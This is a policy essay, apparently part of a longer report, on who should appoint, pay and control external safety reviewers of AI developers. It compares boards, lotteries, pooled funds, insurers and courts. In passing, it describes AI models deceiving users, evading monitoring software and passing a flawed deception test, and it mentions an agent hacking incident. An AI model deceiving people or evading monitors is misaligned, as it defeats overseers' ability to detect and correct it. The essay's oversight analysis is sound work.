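The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, CNBC reports. OpenAI disputed his and Korbak's account. But an engineer who knows only that two colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with METR, and not exactly what they did wrong, will sensibly say less to METR than the rules allow. In a letter Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI to set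 out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". An approved list partly meets this request, because people on it know they may talk, but it gives them less guidance on what they may talk about.

### Between management and the board

Directors normally learn about a company from its managers, who decide what goes into the board papers. Transluce's pilot adds a second source. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so managers can't shorten or soften the bad parts. If the committee wants to know more, it can use the Foundation's rights to information from the company.

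The committee will still depend on what OpenAI lets Transluce see. If managers refuse a request for a training record, the committee will receive Transluce's complete report, but Transluce will have written it without that record. The committee can find out about the refusal because Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, but committee members would have to ask for the record themselves and be able to understand it.

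#### Would a stricter board hear less?

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira (2007) gave a reason to expect managers to hold back in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. In their model, a board both advises the chief executive and monitors them. The chief executive likes the advice but doesn't like being overruled. The events happen in this order:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be.
2. The chief executive, who knows something important that the directors don't, decides whether to tell them.
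3. The board decides how hard to monitor. More effort gives it a better chance of taking the decision out of the chief executive's hands.
4. Whoever ends up in control makes the decision.

A board with more information gives better advice, but it also has more reason to take control, because it would make better decisions. Independent directors care less about what the chief executive wants, so they monitor harder with the same information. A chief executive who foresees this may tell an independent board less than a friendly board.

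A simplified version needs three quantities. Let *A* be what the chief executive gains from better advice, *L* what they lose by being overruled, and *q* the amount by which telling the board raises the chance of being overruled. The chief executive tells the board when

*A* > *qL*.

If *A* is 10 and *L* is 50, the chief executive will share the news with a friendly board whose *q* is 10%, because the average loss from sharing it is only 5, but not with a strict board whose *q* is 30%, because the average loss would be 15. The strict board then gives poor advice and monitors badly, since it doesn't know what to look for. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board.

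The evidence on real boards is mixed. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) found that American boards whose independent directors spent more of their time on monitoring committees did monitor better, for example on executives' pay. But their companies made worse acquisitions and innovated less, which fits the idea that such boards get less of the information they need to advise. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2014) found that after new rules forced companies to add independent directors, the information gap between managers and outside investors narrowed. This counts against the view that stricter directors simply make a company more secretive, though the study didn't directly test what managers told the board.

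#### Would a stricter reviewer hear less?

Safety reviewers resemble the board in the model. They give useful advice when they find a fault that the developer's engineers can fix, but they threaten management when they report it to a committee or the public. By this reasoning, a developer would be most open with reviewers who help a lot and publish little. Goodfire roughly fits this description, since it will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

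Developers also want something from a reviewer that chief executives in the model don't want from a board. A favourable report persuades people only if the reviewer is known to be strict and had a good look. If *C* is the value of that credibility, the developer opens its records when

*A* + *C* > *qL*.

A stricter reviewer raises both *q* and *C*, so the model no longer predicts that strict reviewers are told less. Suppose that *A* and *L* are still 10 and 50, and that a strict reviewer has the same *q* as the strict board, 30%. Without the credibility term, the developer keeps its records closed, but it opens them if a credible report is worth more than 5.

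METR's treatment shows how uncertain the outcome is. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access and more freedom to publish than its other evaluators, which is the opposite of what the original model would suggest. OpenAI and METR agreed on a narrower assessment than METR had proposed, a few months after METR helped write a damaging report about OpenAI's agents. METR was presumably equally strict at both companies, so its strictness alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which may have made a credible report more valuable to it. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that a developer's situation matters at least as much as the reviewer's strictness.

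The model doesn't justify choosing gentle reviewers. A friendly director can still give good advice when told everything, but a safety reviewer who never objects has failed at the main job. Fixing access by contract is a better remedy. In the model, the chief executive decides whether to share news after learning it, but a developer that has already given a reviewer a standing right to read its monitoring records can't easily withdraw that access when something embarrassing appears. Developers could also separate the two jobs by having one outside group help engineers fix AI models and another report to the board.

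### Between the board and everyone else

The public will get two reports from Apollo, covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers could therefore see a conclusion without the evidence for it, though Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

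Transluce has similar redaction terms and is also barred from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The ban covers the whole subject, so Transluce can't avoid it by wording its results carefully.

#### The talks over editorial control

In September both companies promised reviewers freedom to publish. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what reviewers could publish. The companies worried that embedded staff would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the reviewers at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

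Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they built a working relationship. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, which fits the terms METR received a week later.

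OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that reviewers could disclose whether it had made major redactions. In June, however, OpenAI had insisted on approving METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce's terms are closer to what OpenAI described, since Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI's reply didn't mention that a whole class of models might be off limits.

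Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but how much this one restricts the evaluator depends on what counts as confidential. If the term means everything the company hasn't announced, the clause covers nearly everything an embedded reviewer is there to find.

Reviewers also hold back without being told to. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They were honest to disclose this, which no contract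 term would have revealed. A stronger right to publish would not have removed the worry either, because OpenAI could still have declined to invite anyone next time.

#### The case for secrecy

Developers have several good reasons to keep some findings private, the simplest being to protect trade secrets. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a training method would be foolish to let a reviewer describe it to competitors, and would admit fewer reviewers if it had to. The protocols for embedded assessors in OpenAI's November announcement cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could limit this risk without affecting what reviewers publish.

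Security is a stronger reason. If a reviewer discovers that changing one setting hides an agent from the monitoring software, a detailed public report would help anyone who wanted to do the same. In computer security, people who find a fault usually give the company a fixed time to repair it before they publish. Constantin reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time for repairs. This works well for a fault that engineers can repair in a month, but nobody may know how to repair a model's tendency to deceive. If publication has to wait until the fault is fixed, the report might never come out.

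Now that Anthropic is listed, securities law also limits what it can tell shareholders privately. Under Regulation FD, an SEC rule from 2000, a listed company that gives important private information to shareholders who are likely to trade on it must generally give it to the public as well. Anthropic couldn't privately tell ten large funds about a METR finding that was about to delay a model unless they agreed to keep it secret. The funds then generally couldn't trade on the finding until it was public, and most funds don't want that restriction. So competitors and hackers will also learn whatever ordinary shareholders learn about a reviewer's work.

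These are good reasons to hide how a model was trained or how it got past a monitor, but they seldom justify hiding the fact that it did. A reviewer can usually report that an internal model evaded monitoring, that the fault was serious and whether the developer has fixed it, without helping anyone copy the method. Sometimes even those facts reveal something sensitive, such as the existence of an unannounced model. But a ban on disclosing any result about internal-only models also hides the facts that are safe to disclose.

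#### One finding under Transluce's terms

Suppose that in January, Transluce runs one of OpenAI's deception tests on a model that only OpenAI's staff can use. The test flags 30 of 1,000 transcripts. Transluce's own method flags 150, and when its staff read the extra 120, they agree that the model was deceiving its user. They ask OpenAI for training records that might explain why the test missed those transcripts, and OpenAI declines. This case is hypothetical, but the published terms determine most of what would happen next.

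| Who | What they would learn | What they would not |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce's embedded staff | The 30 and the 150, and what the transcripts contain | Why the test missed 120 of them |
| OpenAI's managers | Everything Transluce found, before publication | Nothing; they hold the missing records |
| The Safety and Security Committee | Transluce's complete findings on the model | What the missing records contain, unless it asks for them |
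| Other OpenAI directors | Whatever managers or committee members tell them | Possibly all of it |
| Shareholders and the public | Results on released models, and the fact that OpenAI declined a request | That the internal model deceived its users |

The public might learn a little more. If OpenAI's test has the same weakness on a released model, Transluce can demonstrate the weakness on that model and publish the result. Readers would then know that the test is poor, but not that a more deceptive internal model had passed it. Transluce will also publish how the refused request affected its conclusions, but OpenAI could ask it to remove details that would identify the internal model.

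Readers can learn little from the ban itself, because Transluce announced it before the pilot began and will presumably mention it again in the final report regardless of how the internal model behaved. A redaction made after the reviewer has written its report is more informative, because it suggests that there was something to remove.

OpenAI might release the model in March, a few weeks after the report. The published terms don't specify whether Transluce could then publish its January results. Customers would have a strong interest in the results, and secrecy would be a much weaker reason to withhold them.

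### A vote without the findings

Suppose, then, that shareholders could vote on whether to keep a reviewer. They would mainly want to know whether it was strict or lenient, and without findings they can hardly tell. Say that the two kinds are equally common, that a strict reviewer reports a serious fault in an unreleased model in 40% of years, and that a lenient one does so in 10%. If reviewers could publish such faults, a voter who read about one could be 80% sure that the reviewer was strict:

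0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

After a year with no report of a fault, the figure would fall to 40%. Under a ban like Transluce's, the voter would never see either outcome, so the figure would stay at 50%. The vote would then depend on the reviewer's reputation and on whatever management chose to tell investors. Management could use the vote to remove a strict reviewer by complaining about delays, and the reviewer's best reply would be in a file that voters couldn't see.

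Electing a director who can read the findings and question the reviewer in private would help more. But she would owe the company confidentiality, so she generally couldn't tell the people who elected her what she had read. At the next election, they would have to judge her performance without knowing what she had faced. They would be relying on her character and expertise, as voters often do, and would find out that they had chosen badly only after an accident or a resignation.

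Shareholders can judge the terms of a review without seeing its findings. They can read which requests the developer refused, whether it declined to attest to something, and whether redactions changed a conclusion, provided the reviewer has secured the right to publish those things. They need no secret information to object to a ban on publishing results about internal models, or to vote against directors who accept one, though that vote would be hard to win at a company with a controlling shareholder. If the ban were lifted, people who own no shares could read the results too, and for most of them that would be the only way to learn what the reviewer had found.

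## Could someone other than the developer appoint the reviewer?

A good appointer would understand the work, be able to read the report and have no stake in what the review finds. Shareholders usually can't read the findings, and a delay may cost them money. Developers know the work better than anyone, but have the largest stake in a favourable review. Several other bodies could appoint reviewers instead, and some already do part of the job.

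### A public body

A government can send its own reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests advanced models with its own staff, is funded by taxpayers, and answers to ministers. Brundage and colleagues reported that it had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that it publishes more about its methods and findings than other government testers. A developer can't dismiss the institute's staff, but no British law requires it to take part, so it can stop supplying models.

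The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). It has far fewer resources. Early in 2025 it chose a private company, Scale AI, as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the two would design tests together and Scale would run them. Developers would decide whether to take the tests and whether to show the institute the results.

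A few months later, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Being chosen by the government did not keep Scale independent of a company it might have to test. A public body that appoints reviewers would need a rule for replacing one whose ownership changes.

US national banks, whose examiners Anthropic has compared to METR, pay fees for their supervision. Before the financial crisis, they could sometimes choose their regulator, though not their examiners. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched its regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient and depended on fees from the lenders it supervised. Congress later abolished that office. While government testing is voluntary, AI developers can similarly choose which institute to work with. The main exception is the European Commission's power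 to appoint experts.

Governments could also license private reviewers. CNBC reports that licensed verifiers are one of the main provisions of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft the bill, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. Licensing would exclude the worst firms, but a developer could still choose the most accommodating licensed firm unless the law also assigned reviewers to developers.

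### A lottery among accredited reviewers

Assigning reviewers by lot would take that choice away. This needs a register of qualified reviewers, and a paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues proposes most of what is required to create one. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing of advanced AI. The paper recommends an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties, as well as a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects American financial auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw a reviewer's accreditation.

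The endorsements would let the registrar draw only from people with the right specialty. Developers would pay the registrar a fixed fee, and the registrar would pay the reviewer.

If a fair draw assigns reviewers, an adverse report doesn't lower a reviewer's chance of more work from the client. That makes *p* zero in the earlier calculation, so a reviewer gains no future work by softening a report. In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment was part of a package that made pollution audits much more accurate.

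Developers would probably ask for a right to reject reviewers, and even a limited right could let them avoid the strictest one. Suppose four accredited reviewers can assess deception, and Larch is the strictest. In a plain draw, Northgate, the invented developer, gets Larch a quarter of the time. If Northgate can reject one reviewer without giving a reason, it can always avoid Larch, and the other three have an incentive not to be the strictest. Northgate should be able to object for a stated reason, such as a past leak or a tie to a competitor, and the registrar should decide whether the reason is good enough.

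### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. They model this on the TÜV, the German inspection associations. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into a system that now covers cars and medical devices.

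Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly because competitors who pool money may run into antitrust law. It would take advice from industry and civil society, set eligibility rules for assessors, and rotate those who had worked with one company for long enough. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

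The weak point is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions are voluntary, a company that pays a third of the budget can threaten to leave after a harsh report, and the fund has few ways to penalize it. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could support a substantial expansion of auditing, though they recommend no particular payment model because there is little evidence on the alternatives.

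TÜV's later history also shows the risk of making inspectors compete for clients. In 2018 the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, one of the companies descended from the boiler associations, certified that a mining dam at Brumadinho was stable. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the inspectors. The dam collapsed four months later and killed about 270 people, and Brazilian prosecutors charged employees of both companies. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would avoid having companies hire their own inspectors, but without the fund, using a TÜV would not prevent the same problem.

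A fund that chooses METR as the reviewer still can't make OpenAI open its records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say there is no common way to describe how much access outside evaluators have, and they propose a set of access levels. An outside appointer could use similar levels to specify what the developer must provide. Otherwise, the developer would still control the scope of the review.

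### Donors

Charitable donors already pay for some of the best-known reviewers. METR announced about $71 million in commitments in August, according to its *Updates*. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. The two figures aren't fully comparable because commitments may cover several years, but METR is clearly much better funded than it was.

METR got its first large-scale funding from the Audacious Project. Its other listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has owned Anthropic shares. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers.

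That last rule is stricter than it used to be. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an undated forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. Some ties unrelated to donations remain. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

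Donors decide which reviewers have enough money to operate, but the developer still decides which of them get access. A foundation can't make Meta accept METR as a reviewer. It can stop funding METR, which gives it a different kind of influence, and foundations answer mostly to their own boards. Donations therefore solve much of the payment problem but leave selection, scope and renewal to the developer.

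### Insurers

An insurer loses money when its client causes an accident, so it has a reason to want an accurate review. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services", meaning they are well placed to hire auditors. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI. An early example of an insurer doing its own inspections is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, which sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured.

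An AI insurer could choose the reviewer, read the full report and use it to set the developer's premium. Koivula and Tlaie expect developers to welcome rigorous reviews if the reviews cut their premiums substantially. They note that AI risks may be global and hit many clients at once, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents.

The policy limit also gives the insurer too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose an insurer covers Northgate for up to $500 million, and a serious accident could do $50 billion of damage. A review that lowers the chance of that accident by one percentage point avoids $500 million of expected damage but saves the insurer only $5 million on average, so the insurer wouldn't spend more than $5 million on the review. It would get better value from looking for the smaller faults that produce most claims.

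A developer can also change insurers, or buy no insurance if it has enough cash. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buying AI should require their suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Developers would then need a policy to sell to those governments, though they could still look for an insurer with an undemanding reviewer.

### A court or a settlement

A judge can make a company accept an outside monitor it strongly dislikes. In 2013, after finding that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books, a federal judge appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor its compliance with antitrust law. Apple had to pay him, and it objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and his requests to interview its directors. It asked the courts to remove him, but he served his full two-year term.

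Prosecutors can also negotiate for a monitor, although the company may later get that requirement dropped. In 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud over the 737 MAX and accept a government-approved monitor. A judge rejected the deal, partly because it gave the court too little say over the monitor. Under a 2025 replacement agreement, Boeing avoided a guilty plea and hired its own compliance consultant.

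#### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI is the obvious candidate to be placed under an AI monitor. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, after issuing an investigative subpoena earlier in the autumn. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes a 31-page filing in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that its testing created a public nuisance.

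International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists what the state wants:

- court orders to stop the alleged misconduct
- the return of money or property gained through unfair competition
- the surrender of profits from it
- a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of the 80 or so alleged incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000 per defendant. The penalty could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements separately, but the court orders are probably a bigger threat to OpenAI. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

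Press accounts of the requested remedies don't mention an outside monitor. The Unfair Competition Law does let a court appoint a receiver, who can take charge of property, so appointing a less powerful monitor wouldn't be a large extension. A monitor could also help with the state's complaint that OpenAI hasn't answered "detailed questions" about the incidents, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

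Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the reply of OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on any of the claims. If the two sides settle, they may negotiate the choice of monitor, and OpenAI would surely want to suggest candidates.

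A court can give a reviewer stronger protection than any other appointer can. But it generally appoints one after something has gone wrong, at a single company, and for a limited time.

### Employees, customers and the public

#### Employees

Anthropic's employees can vote their Class E shares on certain special matters, apparently including whether to end the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no published account describes a right to vote on who reviews the company's models.

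Some European employees can already appoint an outside expert. At French companies with at least 50 workers, the elected staff committee can hire a certified expert when management introduces important new technology. The employer normally pays 80% of the cost and can challenge the choice only in court. German works councils have had a related right since 2021. When a council has to assess the use of AI at work, the law presumes it needs an expert, though it must agree the details with the employer. Both rights concern the effects on staff, not whether a model might escape its developer's control. Still, they show that a company can operate with an expert it didn't select.

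Staff know which systems worry them, and the OpenAI dismissals in October gave some of them a reason to want a reviewer they can speak to safely. But many of them own a lot of stock, so they would be choosing someone who could reduce their own wealth. It might be better for a staff committee to share in the choice than to make it alone.

#### Customers

Large customers can make a review a condition of buying. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank that relies on a technology supplier for a critical function must already secure a contractual right to inspect and audit the supplier, or to appoint someone else to do so. Groups of banks share the cost by auditing cloud providers together. A bank that ran a critical function on an AI model could presumably use the same right.

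Such an auditor would answer to the bank and examine the bank's concerns, such as outages and stolen data. It would have little reason to study a model that the developer uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues list payments from business users in high-stakes sectors as one possible way to fund audits, and recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for health or defence. A defence ministry may be the only customer with the bargaining power and the motive to ask about internal models.

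#### The public

A trust could appoint reviewers on the public's behalf. Anthropic's trust has no published power over reviewers, and its trustees choose their own successors. A trust would answer to the public only if someone the public can remove appointed at least some of its trustees.

Voters could instead elect a panel to hire the reviewers. About ten American states elect the officials who regulate electricity companies, and in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Besley and Coate found lower electricity prices in states that did so. But voters notice their electricity bills, and they would have much more trouble judging whether a panel had hired good AI reviewers. Elections would also attract money from the industry. A political group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million for the 2026 elections.

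For now, people without shares mostly have to go through elected officials. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to reopen his agreement with OpenAI on its restructuring, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). He could ignore the request, but he is elected, so the groups can at least campaign against him.

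### Objections

#### There aren't enough reviewers

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide were testing advanced AI for safety full-time, including about 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Money alone won't fix the shortage quickly. METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers despite its new funding, according to remarks by Barnes reported in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had professional contact with the people they review.

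The shortage of reviewers makes a lottery difficult, but it is a weaker argument for letting developers choose. The same few hundred people have to do the work whoever appoints them, and a public body could send them where the risk is greatest rather than where developers invite them. Small groups could also combine their skills for a large job. The field can also grow. Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding.

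#### The industry could capture the appointer

Financial auditing gives good reason to worry that an AI registrar could be captured. KPMG hired staff from the American board that inspects auditors and obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the board planned to check. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI registrar would also struggle to keep its best people from leaving for richer employers. If captured, it could compromise every review at once, while the damage from one developer picking a lenient reviewer is mostly confined to that developer.

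Cooling-off periods would help against capture, as would publishing each appointment and the reasons for it. Another remedy is to have a registrar assign reviewers and a different body check a sample of their work. The present system is also open to capture, because the company under review appoints the reviewer directly.

#### Strangers could leak secrets

A developer may reasonably worry about the security of reviewers it hasn't vetted. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they hadn't accessed anything sensitive. A group holding the details of an unreleased model would be a much more attractive target.

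Whoever appoints the reviewers could vet them, and the developer could object to a particular person for a stated reason. Only some of the reviewers could see the most sensitive material, and only on the developer's premises. Developers can also protect their secrets without broad control over the report. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic may ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture.

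#### It would slow everything down

Suppose a registrar takes 10 business days to draw and vet a reviewer, who then needs 10 more to learn the developer's systems and 20 to run the tests. If the process starts when a model is ready, it delays the release by eight weeks. Evaluators now often get 10 to 14 days' notice, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do.

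Appointing reviewers for fixed terms, instead of for each model, would remove the first four weeks. A reviewer already in place could also start testing during training. Testing the model properly takes the remaining 20 days, and it would take just as long with a reviewer chosen by the developer, unless the developer cut the tests short.

#### Minority investors may want less caution

A short calculation gives the conditions under which minority shareholders would want a strict review. Let *D* be what a delay costs shareholders and *r* the amount by which a review lowers the chance of a disaster. Let *L* be what shareholders would lose in the disaster and *H* the harm to everyone else. The review benefits shareholders when

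*rL* > *D*,

but it benefits society as a whole when

*r*(*L* + *H*) > *D*.

Suppose a review delays a $1 trillion company's model at a cost of $10 billion, but cuts the chance of a company-destroying disaster by half a percentage point. The review saves shareholders $5 billion on average, so they lose $5 billion on net. If the disaster would also do $5 trillion of harm to others, the review is worth $30 billion, three times its cost. Lawsuits over that harm can't give shareholders a reason to want the review, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth.

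Investors who own the whole market would bear some of *H* through their other shares, but support for an AI committee at Amazon was weak, so there is only modest reason to hope they would press for outside review. Controllers may also be more careful than other investors. Anthropic's founders and trust agreed to hold back Mythos, and a board that answered to impatient investors might have released it.

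Minority shareholders are therefore poor candidates to appoint a reviewer by themselves. A veto over early dismissal would suit them better. With it, they could keep a reviewer whom the founder wanted to remove, but they couldn't force out a strict reviewer or bring in a lenient one. At worst, they could stop the founder from replacing a lenient reviewer early.

### The appointers compared

The rows for public bodies, donors and courts describe existing practice. The others show how an arrangement would probably work for AI safety reviews.

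| Appointer | Who selects? | Who pays? | Who can end the work? | Who receives the report? | To whom does the appointer answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Government officials | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The public body; also the developer if testing is voluntary | The public body and the developer | Ministers or the legislature |
| Lottery | Chance, within a specialty | Developers, through a fixed fee | The registrar, for stated reasons | The registrar and the developer's board; the public gets an edited version | Whoever appoints the registrar |
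| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The fund; also a developer that refuses access | The fund and the developer | Its nonprofit board; also its contributors if payment is voluntary |
| Donors | The developer, from groups that donors support | Donors | The developer; donors can stop future grants | The developer; the public gets what the terms allow | Mostly their own boards |
| Insurer | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer; also a developer that changes insurer | The insurer and the developer | Its shareholders and insurance regulators |
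| Court or settlement | A judge or public lawyer, sometimes from the company's nominees | The developer | The court or the public lawyer | The court or the public lawyer, and the company | Higher courts, or voters if the lawyer is elected |
| Employees | Elected staff representatives | Mostly the developer | The representatives | The representatives and management | The staff |
| Customers | One large customer or a group | The customers | The customers, within their contract | The customers | Their own owners and regulators |
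| Public trust or elected panel | Trustees or panel members | The developer or taxpayers | The trustees or panel | The trustees or panel; the public gets an edited version | Voters, or whoever appoints the trustees |
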